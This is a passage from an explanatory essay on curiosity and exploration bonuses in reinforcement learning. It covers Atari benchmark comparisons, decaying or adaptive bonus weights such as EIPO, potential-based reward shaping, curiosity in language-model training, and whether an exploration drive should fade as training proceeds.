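The bonus made a very large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, and little or none in the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewarding next-screen error worked worse than giving no bonus, because the agent kept stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so an agent standing at a doorway can't tell which room it will be in after the next step. That uncertainty never goes away, so the agent kept receiving the bonus, as it would from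 watching a noisy television.

### The same bonuses in one agent

By 2019, many papers had reported record scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they used different learning algorithms, trained for different lengths of time and often tested only a few games. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added each of the leading bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games.

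They also tested two kinds of plain randomness. An ε-greedy agent takes a share of its actions at random, and here that share fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames. NoisyNets adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network, so its estimates and choices vary from moment to moment.

Bonuses did help on Montezuma's Revenge, where ε-greedy exploration did poorly, but the newer bonuses only matched the 2016 pseudo-count method, which reached about 5,000 points. On the other five hard games, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no advantage for bonuses over ε-greedy, which scored much higher on Gravitar. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy on every game except Seaquest, and random network distillation only matched ε-greedy. NoisyNets gave the most consistent results across all the games, although it did little for Montezuma's Revenge.

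This control mainly undermines comparisons between papers. On Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts had averaged only 3,700 points with the weaker agent of 2016, so some of the apparent progress in exploration came from better learning algorithms. The comparison by Burda and colleagues is more reliable because they ran the same algorithm with and without the bonus, but the size of their gains still depended on that algorithm. The bonus gave Rainbow no visible advantage in some games, including Private Eye and Venture, where it had helped PPO a great deal.

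The 2019 test put random network distillation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it ran for about a tenth as many frames as the original experiment and left out other techniques that had been critical to the original score. With longer training, agents with bonuses might have outperformed those without them. The result still rules out the claim that adding curiosity to a competent agent generally makes it better at games.

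### Where the hard games stand in 2026

Marlos Machado, a co-author of the 2019 benchmark, has since helped build Wayfarer, an agent that uses intrinsic rewards differently. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes how Wayfarer's main policy trains only on the game's points, while intrinsic rewards train a separate set of skills, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder. The main policy can choose a skill as if it were a single action.

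Wayfarer finds skills by training a network to pick out features of the screen that change slowly as the agent moves around. These features tend to reflect which part of the game the agent has reached. For each feature, Wayfarer trains one skill to raise its value and another to lower it. The network is also trained to predict which action the agent took from pairs of screens, which steers it toward things the agent can influence and away from countdown timers and passing traffic. In Private Eye, one skill could reach a gun after 6% of training. An agent choosing single actions would need about 600 correct decisions in a row to do the same.

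On ten hard games, Wayfarer's median score was 69% of the human level after 200 million frames. It beat Rainbow and roughly equalled DreamerV3, which learns from several copies of the game at once. In a shorter test with three runs per game, the agent's median score was 2.51 times as high with skills as without them, and its average score was 1.21 times as high. Wayfarer also uses noisy weights and did worse when ε-greedy exploration replaced them, so the skills and the noise seem to complement each other. Like other agents that learn from a single copy of the game, Wayfarer has never finished with a positive score in Pitfall!.

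Much higher scores come from a method that doesn't train the agent to seek novelty. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game, each taking mostly random actions for a few steps. Their program then picks the surviving copy with the most points, breaking ties in favour of the most unfamiliar screen, as measured by random network distillation. It restarts the failed copies from that copy's saved position and continues the search. Afterwards, a second program trains an ordinary policy to repeat and improve on the best routes, using only the game's own rewards.

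The resulting policies averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 in Pitfall!, compared with 8,152 and −3 for the 2018 agent. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty measure, the search failed, so random actions and restarts alone were not enough. But the search has an advantage over ordinary agents because it can return to any saved position. Go-Explore, an earlier method that also uses saved positions, had already reached 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge. The search also relies on a few rules written for each game, such as treating the loss of a life as failure. Training the final policy takes far more resources than the search.

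Some recent work still improves the bonus. Agents trained with Hou and colleagues' learning-progress reward reached a meaningful score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while those trained with random network distillation needed 50 million. This comparison is between two bonuses, so it doesn't show how either compares with added noise.

In *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025) trained an agent in a small grid world using a novelty bonus combined with a language model's rating of how much each new view would help the agent reach its goal. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a square, and it gets a reward only at the end. Without any bonus it learned nothing. With novelty alone, one run averaged a reward of more than 0.6, one stayed near zero and one finished between 0.2 and 0.4. With both,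 two runs reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination is better, but the best run used novelty alone, and three runs per method are too few to tell when the results vary this much. The evidence that having a bonus is better than having none is stronger, although again they didn't test a bonus made of random numbers.

### Curiosity in language models that search for solutions

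*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) applied curiosity to a very different kind of exploration, the search for an answer to a single hard problem. A language model writes a program that constructs an answer, an evaluator scores the answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model before it tries again. A full run has 50 rounds and allows 25,600 attempts at the same problem. If the score is the only reward, training may concentrate on whatever worked early and abandon an approach that needed several more refinements to succeed.

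A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal state changes with each one. Feng and colleagues train a small network to predict the next internal state from the current state and the chosen token. They use the prediction error as a curiosity bonus, much as in Schmidhuber's early design, but their network models the language model instead of an outside world. The program compares each error with the average for the round, so an unusually predictable step can lower the reward. It applies the bonus only where the language model chose a token other than its most likely one, and reduces the bonus's weight over the run to a fixed minimum.

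The most important comparison is with the same system when the curiosity weight is set to zero. The table gives some of the results, each averaged over three runs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Problem | Model size | Without curiosity | With curiosity | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadamard matrix (higher is better) | 8 | 0.5809 | 0.6048 | 4.1% |
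| | 14 | 0.5864 | 0.6061 | 3.4% |
| | 235 | 0.7846 | 0.9284 | 18.3% |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 8 | 0.380995 | 0.380932 | 0.02% |
| | 235 | 0.380918 | 0.380880 | 0.01% |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | all three | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | none |
| Removing noise from gene data, Tabula set (higher is better) | 8 | 0.6468 | 0.7165 | 10.8% |
| | 235 | 0.7254 | 0.7408 | 2.1% |

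Curiosity also helped on three other mathematical problems, by less than 1% each. Differences this small can matter because the aim is to beat the best known answer. But in their main results, Feng and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, and they acknowledge that differences in averages don't establish statistical significance. For most problems, they chose the curiosity weight by trying several values on those same problems with the middle-sized model, which probably makes curiosity look more helpful than it is. On some of the problems, the highest value gave worse results than no curiosity.

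The experiment also doesn't show that the prediction error caused the improvement. Any bonus on unlikely tokens might keep the model from settling too soon, even if the size of the bonus were random. Feng and colleagues varied the weight, the type of predictor and the internal states it reads, but none of these tests replaced the error with random numbers. Yu and colleagues made that substitution in their simulated landscape, and random rewards did almost as well as real ones.

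The programs were more varied with curiosity, but the measure of variety compares only their length, number of lines and characters, so two programs that express the same idea in different styles would count as diverse.

### The alarm and the display

An agent can follow its bonus perfectly and still learn less than it could have. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a simple imaginary machine. It has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a choice that it can't take back:

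- **Inspect.** The machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark.
- **Play.** The display stays on. Each time the agent presses a button, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a fair coin toss. The agent never gets the report.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows from the start how the display works.

An agent that inspects gives up nothing it could have learned, because it knows the display's rule and could toss coins to produce a record just like the one it would have seen. An agent that plays loses the report for good. However long the alarm has been silent, the agent can never be sure that it won't ring later. Viteri and colleagues define one policy as exploring better than another if its records are enough to reproduce what the other would have recorded, whatever the truth about the world,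 and the reverse is impossible. By this definition, inspecting explores better than every policy that might skip the inspection.

A count bonus still rewards play more than inspection. Every reading takes one of four values, and the bonus for a value shrinks each time that value recurs. After inspection, nearly every reading is zero, because the dark display and the silent alarm both register as zero. In play mode, the agent keeps seeing all four values. Over 100 readings, an agent that inspects collects at most about 20 in total bonuses, while one that plays and presses both digit buttons equally often collects about 31. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection.

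A reward for surprise leads to the same choice. The colour is random, with two equally likely values, so each reading of the active display always provides one bit of surprise, while the dark display provides none. Empowerment, which rewards influence over future observations, also favours play, because the agent controls the digit and so has one bit of influence whenever the display is active, but it has no influence over the alarm. None of the three rewards depends on whether an observation reveals anything the agent doesn't already know about the machine.

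Information gain does depend on that, and it leads the agent to inspect if earlier rewards count for more or the agent has a fixed deadline. Suppose the agent initially believes that the alarm has an even chance of ringing and that each extra step of delay is half as likely as the one before. It can then expect to gain two bits in total. Inspection supplies one bit immediately, while an agent that plays has to wait for both. If the agent adds up its rewards forever without discounting, both choices yield two bits and it no longer prefers inspection.

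How a reward measures changes in belief also matters. For example, an agent might face sixteen equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts. One action reveals all four facts together, and another reveals three of them one by one but never the fourth. A reward that adds up how far each probability moves gives 1.875 for the complete answer, because the true world's probability rises by 15/16 and the other probabilities fall by a total of 15/16. Each fact revealed separately moves the probabilities by a total of 1, so the incomplete answer earns 3. Information gain ranks the two actions correctly, giving 4 bits for the complete answer and 3 bits for the incomplete one. The Brier reward, which squares the changes in probability before adding them, also ranks them correctly.

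Viteri and colleagues prove that, for these two rewards, a policy that explores strictly better always earns a higher undiscounted total if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each some probability. This guarantee doesn't cover the alarm, because its delay could be any whole number. The proofs assume an agent that maximizes the bonus perfectly, with no other reward and no difficulties in training, so they can't be used to predict any Atari agent's score. But they do show that better optimization won't fix a bonus that rewards the wrong thing.

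### Rare rewards and learnable novelty

The Atari results may vary so much because games differ in how much novelty helps an agent find points. In Montezuma's Revenge, an unfamiliar screen usually means a new room or object, and new rooms lead to points. Seeking novelty therefore helps the agent find points that are too rare to guide it on their own. When Burda and colleagues trained an agent on novelty alone, it still found more than half of the rooms. In an easy game, the agent meets its extrinsic reward often enough to learn from it directly. A novelty bonus then mostly distracts it from scoring, which is how Ali Taïga and colleagues explain why bonuses can hurt performance.

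These drives don't always help when rewards are rare. The rewards in Pitfall! are so far apart that neither random network distillation nor Wayfarer's skills led to a positive score, although some of those skills could get the agent across deadly pools and over holes.

A bonus can also outlast its usefulness within a single game. Once the agent trained by Burda and colleagues had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent may have kept seeking out such moments because they are hard to survive and so stay rare in its experience.

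Novelty is also a poor guide to long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for reaching a new room is too small and too distant to outweigh those points. The agent only rarely stumbled on the right plan.

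### Exploration learned from people

Large language models may need less help from a drive because their training already gives them knowledge of what is worth trying. An Atari agent has to learn from scratch that keys open doors, while a language model has been trained on many passages about keys and doors. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes how training on huge collections of text gives a model broad knowledge of the world before reinforcement learning begins. It lists intrinsic rewards as one way to make such models explore, along with more random sampling, tree search and a well-chosen order of problems.

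Some systems use written instructions to make a language model explore. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025), a model receives instructions to explore an app exhaustively and find all its features, along with written notes from earlier visits. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) has a language model read a list of saved positions in a text game and choose the most promising one to continue from. Mhammedi and Cohan's search also chooses where to continue from, but it uses points and a novelty measure.

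A model that has learned a lot from text can still explore inefficiently. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), models look at a handwritten digit through a small movable window. When the program described the model's progress only in text, GLM-4.6V returned to places it had already seen on about 62% of its steps, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so on 16%. Adding a map of the visited squares cut Gemini's figure to 6%. A count-based bonus would discourage such repetition during training, but here a better record of past moves was enough to reduce it.

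Feng and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between what a model already knows and what curiosity adds. On the Hadamard problem, moving from the smallest model to the largest raised the score by 0.20 without curiosity. Adding curiosity raised the smallest model's score by 0.02 and the largest model's by 0.14. If knowledge from human text made a drive redundant, curiosity should help larger models less. Its benefit did shrink with model size on the Tabula gene data, from 0.07 to 0.015, but it grew on the Hadamard problem.

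## Should the drive fade as training goes on?

A bonus that helps an agent find its task can later lead the agent to neglect it. Suppose that finishing the task earns 1 point per episode, but the agent can instead spend the episode wandering for ten steps, with a bonus of 0.15 at each step. With no discounting and the bonus at full weight (β = 1), wandering earns 1.5 points, so the best policy for the combined reward never finishes the task. More training doesn't fix this, because it only makes the agent better at collecting the combined reward. Lowering the weight fixes it, because wandering earns 1.5β, which is less than 1 once β falls below about 0.67.

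The bonus could also shrink over time. If the program divides it by √n in the nth episode, wandering earns 1.5 in the first episode, 1.06 in the second and 0.87 in the third. From the third episode on, finishing earns more than wandering.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), Chen, Hong and colleagues built a small navigation game. The agent earns a point for every step it spends at a goal near the top of the map. At the start of each episode, the program scatters red dots at new positions along a corridor at the bottom, so the dots keep producing a bonus under random network distillation. Over five training runs, an agent with a constant bonus did worse than an agent with no bonus because the dots distracted it. The agent with no bonus wasn't the best either, possibly because it never found the goal in some runs. A bonus that helped the agent find the goal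 and then faded might avoid both problems.

How the drive fades can depend on how familiar the agent is with its world, how long training has run, how well the agent performs its task, or the length of a "childhood" that evolution has set. The choice matters for Byrnes's proposal because he wants the drive to fade for a particular reason.

### Bonuses that fade by themselves

Many bonuses fade without a schedule. A count bonus shrinks with each visit, and a learning-progress bonus runs out when the agent has nothing left to learn. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) gives an example from language models trained to solve mathematics problems.

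One of their bonuses uses a critic, here a network that estimates the reward a partly written solution will earn. The critic has several output "heads", which share most of the network but can each train on a different random sample of the model's attempts. The heads' estimates tend to be similar for kinds of solution that the model has tried often. The bonus is the standard deviation of these estimates, so it's large where they differ widely. For a simplified class of environments, Dai and colleagues prove that this bonus approaches a standard count-based one as data accumulates.

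The average disagreement fell steadily during training, although the weight on the bonus stayed constant. Disagreement was higher on questions outside the training set than on those in it. This kind of bonus therefore fades only on inputs similar to those the model has trained on, and can return on unfamiliar ones.

The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 46.5 to 48.5 with four heads and to 48.6 with sixteen, but two heads made almost no difference. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from curiosity, because the training method also averages the heads' estimates, and an average may be more accurate than a single estimate. In the four-head version, every head trained on all the data. The theorem predicts no disagreement between heads in that case, so it can't explain the gain.

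A novelty bonus doesn't fade if the agent keeps encountering new things. The moving red dots in Chen and colleagues' game can hold an agent's interest indefinitely, as a noisy television can.

### Fading on a schedule

A decay schedule lowers β according to the training clock, whatever the agent has learned. If t is the current step, T the last one and β₀ the starting weight, two common schedules are:

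linear: β = β₀ · (1 − t/T)

cosine: β = β₀ · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

A quarter of the way through training, the linear schedule has cut the weight to 75% of its starting value and the cosine schedule to 85%. Three quarters of the way through, they have cut it to 25% and 15%. A staircase schedule holds the weight high and then cuts it abruptly.

Dai and colleagues compared these schedules directly, using a bonus based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The earlier curiosity bonuses mostly reward surprise at the world, but this one rewards the model for writing answers that it considered unlikely. For an answer of L tokens, the bonus is the average surprisal per token:

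B = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave each token before writing it. A program checks the final answer and awards r = 1 if it is correct and r = −1 if it is wrong. The total reward is

r + β · min(|r|/3, B)

The minimum caps the bonus, since the model might otherwise learn to write strange answers just to earn it. With β = 1, the bonus can't exceed one third of a point, so even the most surprising wrong answer earns less than any correct one.

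Suppose the model gave the tokens of one answer a typical probability of 0.9 and those of another 0.7. The bonuses would be about 0.11 and 0.36, and the cap would reduce the second to 0.33. If both answers are correct, their rewards are 1.11 and 1.33, so training favours the less familiar answer. If both are wrong, their rewards are −0.89 and −0.67, so training discourages the confident mistake more strongly.

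The bonus affected the model's confidence as well as its exploration. With the bonus, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training, whereas without it this difference disappeared as training went on.

The schedule comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, which trained for 300 steps. The four tests were MATH, AMC 2023 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The scores in the table are percentages.

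| Weight on the bonus | Average of four tests | MATH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 | 87.3 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Constant | 48.2 | 85.1 | 20.8 | 39.0 |
| Linear decay | 48.7 | 85.4 | 23.3 | 40.4 |
| Cosine decay | 49.7 | 86.7 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| Held high, then cut | 50.6 | 87.7 | 23.5 | 48.5 |

A constant bonus gave the same average as no bonus, and all three fading bonuses did better. Under the constant bonus, the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating. Dai and colleagues conclude that the bonus's weight has to decay and that exploration has to be strong early on. They think linear and cosine decay weaken the bonus too soon.

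The training algorithm suggests another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't test. For each question, the model writes eight answers. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers are right and four are wrong, with no bonus, they get training signals of +1 and −1. If all eight are right, but the four less confident ones get a bonus of 0.15 and the other four get 0.05, the average reward is 1.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the signals are again +1 and −1. Training then pushes the model toward less confident answers as strongly as it pushed it toward correct ones in the first case.

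When every answer in a group is right, halving β doesn't help, because it halves both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation GRPO divides them by. Only a weight at or extremely close to zero removes the effect. Such groups become more common as the model improves, so a gradual decline could leave the bonus doing harm until nearly the end of training, while an abrupt cut to zero would stop the harm at once. If that is what happened, part of the benefit of fading comes from the way GRPO scales rewards, and a lasting bonus might do less harm under another algorithm.

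The evidence is also thin, covering one small model and one subject, and Dai and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their scores on the harder tests average 16 attempts at each problem, but all from the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain on the 2024 set is less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the set. They also used the winning schedule for their main results on the same tests, which probably overstates the method's benefit. A constant bonus was probably a poor choice for this model, but the ranking of the three fading schedules could easily change in a second run.

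### Letting the agent's score set the weight

A preset schedule requires the designer to guess when exploration will stop being useful. If the weight reaches zero before the agent has found any extrinsic reward, the agent may never find it. Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the weight during training instead.

Their idea is to restrict which policies the agent may choose. It should collect as much total reward as it can, but only with a policy that earns as much extrinsic reward as the best possible policy would:

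maximize J_total(π), subject to J_ext(π) = max J_ext

J is the expected return of a policy π, counting either all rewards or only the extrinsic ones. Under this constraint, the bonus can only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. The wandering agent earns no extrinsic reward by wandering, so the constraint rules out wandering however large the bonus is.

Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy would earn, so EIPO trains two policies together. A task policy trains on extrinsic reward alone and stands in for the unknown best policy. An exploring policy trains on

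(1 + α) · extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

where α is a number that the program adjusts. A higher α makes the bonus count for less. The training works like this:

1. The exploring policy acts, and the task policy learns from the resulting experience.
2. When this stops helping, the task policy acts and the exploring policy learns.
3. The program then estimates which policy earns more extrinsic reward. If the exploring policy earns less, α rises. If it earns more, α falls.

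Suppose the exploring policy earns 1.5 points of bonus by wandering, while the task policy earns 1 point of extrinsic reward by finishing. The exploring policy earns less extrinsic reward, so α rises. Once α passes 0.5, finishing is worth more than 1.5 points to the exploring policy, so it starts to finish as well. The relative weight on the bonus is then 1/(1 + α), or about 0.67. This matches the earlier threshold without the designer having to calculate it.

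If neither policy has found any extrinsic reward, there is no gap between them to raise α, so the exploring policy can keep exploring. In the game with the red dots, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, levelled off while the agent was finding the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus and at least five runs per method in each game. They measured the probability that a run of one method would outscore a run of another, averaged across games. An agent with a constant bonus had a 0.49 probability of beating an agent trained on extrinsic reward alone, in line with Ali Taïga and colleagues' benchmark. EIPO's probability was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also beat NoisyNets.

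A simple linear decay did better than a constant bonus, and EIPO had a 0.59 probability of beating linear decay. In EIPO, α rose during training in most games, shifting the agent from exploring to exploiting, but it fell in others. In Carnival, α dropped near the end of training and the agent's score jumped at the same time. A preset decay schedule would have reduced the bonus just when the agent benefited from more of it.

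Chen and colleagues also tried several constant weights on a selection of games, and no single weight helped consistently. A large bonus worked better than a small one in James Bond, which researchers usually consider easy to explore. The right weight, let alone the right schedule, would be hard to predict from a description of the game.

EIPO's advantage comes mainly from games where a constant bonus does harm. In the games where random network distillation had already beaten training on extrinsic reward alone, average scores relative to that training were 436 for EIPO, 427 for a constant bonus with the same scaling of extrinsic rewards, and 384 for linear decay. The confidence intervals run from about 100 to over 800, so the results in these games don't favor any one method. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity bonus, and Chen and colleagues suspect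 that its settings may need to change with the bonus.

EIPO avoids the need to settle whether the bonus should fade to zero, at least for ordinary tasks. The task policy never receives the bonus and only learns from experience that the exploring policy gathered. The exploring policy can therefore keep receiving the bonus without making the task policy worse. Mhammedi and Cohan's search makes a similar separation.

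### Evolving a childhood

Biology suggests giving an agent a distinct period for exploration. Schembri, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2007), in *Evolving childhood's length and learning parameters in an intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning robot*, let an evolutionary algorithm set the length of that period. The robot builds up skills in childhood under intrinsic rewards, then learns as an adult to combine them to earn extrinsic reward. The algorithm favours robots that do well as adults, so it favours childhood curiosity only when that curiosity improves adult performance.

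Evolution can also shape the rewards. *Evolving internal reinforcers for an intrinsically motivated reinforcement-learning robot* describes a system that uses evolution to discover which events a simulated robot should build skills around. In earlier systems, designers specified those events. The paper also begins to explore intrinsic rewards based on how quickly skills improve.

Such a search has to balance the skill gained from a longer childhood against the adult days lost. Suppose a robot lives for 100 days and has a skill of c/(c + 10) after c days of childhood, so it learns quickly at first and then more slowly. As an adult, it earns an amount equal to its skill every day. Its lifetime earnings are (100 − c) · c/(c + 10), which is highest when childhood lasts about 23 days. If the robot lives for 1,000 days, the best childhood is nearly four times as long, at about 90 days, but takes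 up only 9% of its life instead of 23%.

The right length therefore depends on how long the agent will live and how hard its world is to learn. Evolution can find a good length for robots that live in similar worlds, but if that length is fixed at birth, childhood ends at the set time even for a robot that has learned nothing. Byrnes's analogy with childhood fits this design well, but he would end the drive because the agent has acquired something better.

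### Shaping rewards so that nothing needs to fade

Some extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged however long they last. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to design them. The paper addresses the problem of agents exploiting rewards meant to guide them. For example, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward its goal and not penalized for moving away.

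Their solution gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by going back. Suppose the potential in a corridor is the number of squares from the left-hand end and γ is 1. A step to the right earns 1 and a step to the left costs 1, so an agent that walks back and forth for ten steps and ends where it began gains nothing.

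The same holds with discounting. Over an episode of n steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, leaving a total of γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the total is always −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy from a given starting point. The extra reward therefore can't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy much easier to learn by giving the agent useful feedback at every step.

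A curiosity bonus normally breaks this rule. It rewards the agent for entering an unfamiliar room and subtracts nothing when the agent leaves. It also depends on the agent's history, while Ng and colleagues' potential depends only on the current state. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change over time, so a designer could base a potential on novelty. But any reward the agent gained from novelty would then be subtracted later, and a perfect planner would see no advantage in seeking it. Such a reward can steer the agent's learning toward new places without giving it a lasting motive to go there.

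Potential-based shaping shows that an extra reward doesn't have to fade to leave the best policy for the task unchanged. But shaping can't simply replace a curiosity drive, because it works best when the designer already has a rough idea of which states are promising, and curiosity is most useful when nobody knows.

### Reasons to keep some of the drive

Fading the bonus to zero can leave an agent unprepared for change. Suppose a new wing opens in the agent's building after 1,000 episodes. If the bonus shrinks with the number of episodes, ten steps of wandering now add about 0.05 to the agent's reward instead of 1.5, so it has very little reason to look inside. A bonus that depends on visits to each room would still give the agent the full 0.15 per step in the new wing, because it has never been there.

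Visit counts don't solve every problem of this kind. If a prize moves into a room the agent has already entered a thousand times, the room's high count still makes it look familiar. The agent needs some reason to recheck what it has learned, as it did with the slowly drifting quantity in Linke and colleagues' experiment.

A schedule is even harder to justify for an agent that learns throughout its life. Its training has no final step T to count back from, and a single weight β that falls with age can't reflect that the agent may be an expert in one subject and a beginner in another.

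Some designers therefore keep the bonus from falling below a set minimum. Feng and colleagues did this when searching for solutions to mathematical problems, as did Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) when training a model to study textbooks in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*. Their model has to prove a mathematical statement and can consult a book while it works, by viewing the table of contents, searching for keywords or reading a section. The researchers removed the exercise solutions from the books so that the model can't just look up the proof.

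The model gains 1 point for a correct proof and loses 1 for an incorrect one. A correct proof also earns a bonus if the model successfully consulted the book at least once. The bonus starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve to 0.25 over 50 training steps. It creates a drive to seek information, though not curiosity in the usual sense, because it rewards consulting the book even if the book contains nothing new to the model. Kong and colleagues kept the bonus above zero because they expected a stronger model to have less reason to consult a book.

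That expectation was correct. They trained several versions of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a model with 35 billion parameters, using different rewards. "Tool credit" in the table is a further adjustment, in which a frozen copy of the original model judges whether each consultation was useful.

| Training | Correct proofs | Attempts that used the book | Consultations per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 36.9% | 1.5 |
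| Correctness only | 74.9% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| Correctness and tool credit | 76.2% | 7.0% | 0.3 |
| Correctness and bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% | 5.9 |
| All three | 79.5% | 58.4% | 3.0 |

Training for correctness alone made the model much better at proofs but almost eliminated its use of the book. The bonus reversed that decline and improved accuracy by another 2.1 percentage points. The improvement was 1.1 points on books from the training set, 2.0 on new books and 2.9 on probability and statistics, which the training had left out. This pattern fits the argument that information-seeking matters more with unfamiliar material, although the differences are small.

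The book remained useful even to a capable model. After training with all three rewards, the model proved 79.5% of the statements with the book and 71.7% without it. A model trained with the bonus but no tool credit consulted the book about twice as often and proved fewer statements, so the bonus had evidently rewarded some useless reading. Kong and colleagues got their best result by combining a drive with a way to judge whether following it had helped.

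Comparing a bonus that fell to 0.25 with no bonus at all doesn't show whether the floor was necessary. A bonus that fell to zero might have worked just as well. Fifty steps of training are also weak evidence about an agent that learns for years.

A permanent bonus is less dangerous in this design than it was for the wandering agent, because the model receives it only for a correct proof. However large the bonus is, the model never gets more reward for failing with the book than for succeeding without it. A floor of 0.25 would also be harmless to the wandering agent, since ten steps would earn 0.375 and finishing would earn 1. If finishing earned only 0.3, the agent would go back to wandering. Whether a designer can safely keep some of the drive depends on both its size and what the agent has to do to collect it.

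### Human childhood as a model

People explore differently as they grow up, and psychologists often compare the change to cooling in search algorithms. These algorithms begin with large random changes and make smaller ones as they approach a good solution. Giron and colleagues (2023) tested this comparison in *Developmental Changes in Exploration Resemble Stochastic Optimization*, using data from 281 people aged 5 to 55 who looked for rewards among many options. Similar options tended to give similar rewards.

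Giron and colleagues described each person's behaviour with a model that separates random choice, a preference for uncertain options, and the tendency to generalize from one option to its neighbours. All three changed quickly in childhood and levelled off in adulthood. With age, people's exploration narrowed and their choices became less random, but they also became better at using what they had already seen.

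This supports the idea that a learner should explore more broadly at the beginning, but not that the drive should fade to zero, because the changes levelled off and adults still explored. The study also compared people of different ages instead of following the same people through childhood. It measured only choices, which can't show how strong the underlying drive was. Adults might try fewer options because their urge to explore has weakened, or because they generalize well, learn more from each option and so need fewer. The second explanation is closer to what Byrnes has in mind.

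### Knowing the world and knowing how to explore

An agent that has seen every room in a building no longer needs a bonus for entering new ones, which is a good reason for the drive to fade. But the agent may be no better at exploring than when it started, and it would need the drive again in a second building. An agent that had learned how to explore could enter the second building without a bonus, work out what it needed to know and look for it efficiently.

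Byrnes's claim concerns only an agent that has learned how to explore. Neither a bonus that runs out in a familiar world nor a schedule that ends after a certain number of steps tests that claim. Dai and colleagues cut their bonus at a chosen point in training and measured how well the model solved problems, but they didn't measure how well it explored without the bonus. EIPO adjusts the weight of its bonus according to extrinsic reward, which an agent can increase just by learning the game. Schembri and colleagues' robots acquire skills during childhood, but a skill such as reaching for an object is different from knowing which skill to practise next.

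None of these experiments tests Byrnes's claim. A test would have to reduce the drive as the agent's skill at exploring improved, and then put the agent in worlds it had never seen. It would also have to compare that agent with one that kept the drive and one whose drive faded at the same rate regardless of skill.

Kong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave their model books and subjects that were absent from its training. The model received no rewards during these tests, yet it still consulted the book in more than half of its attempts. But its weights were also frozen, so the habit could not have changed. The informative next step would be to continue training with the bonus set to zero. If the model kept consulting books where they helped, it would have learned something that could replace the drive. If its use of them fell toward the 6.7% that correctness-only training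 produced, the habit would still have depended on the drive.

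## Can an agent explore well without any drive to explore?

An agent that wants only points can still have good reason to try something unfamiliar. Suppose it faces two levers. One pays 1 point at every pull. The agent has never touched the other, and knows only that it either always pays 3 (with a chance of 0.2) or always pays 0. The unknown lever pays 0.6 on average, so an agent with one pull left should take the known one. With N pulls left, the agent can try the unknown lever once and then stay with whichever is better, for an expected total of

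0.2 × 3N + 0.8 × (N − 1) = 1.4N − 0.8

Sticking with the known lever for N pulls earns N. Trying the other lever first earns more on average whenever more than two pulls remain. With ten pulls left, it earns an average of 13.2, compared with 10 for sticking with the known lever.

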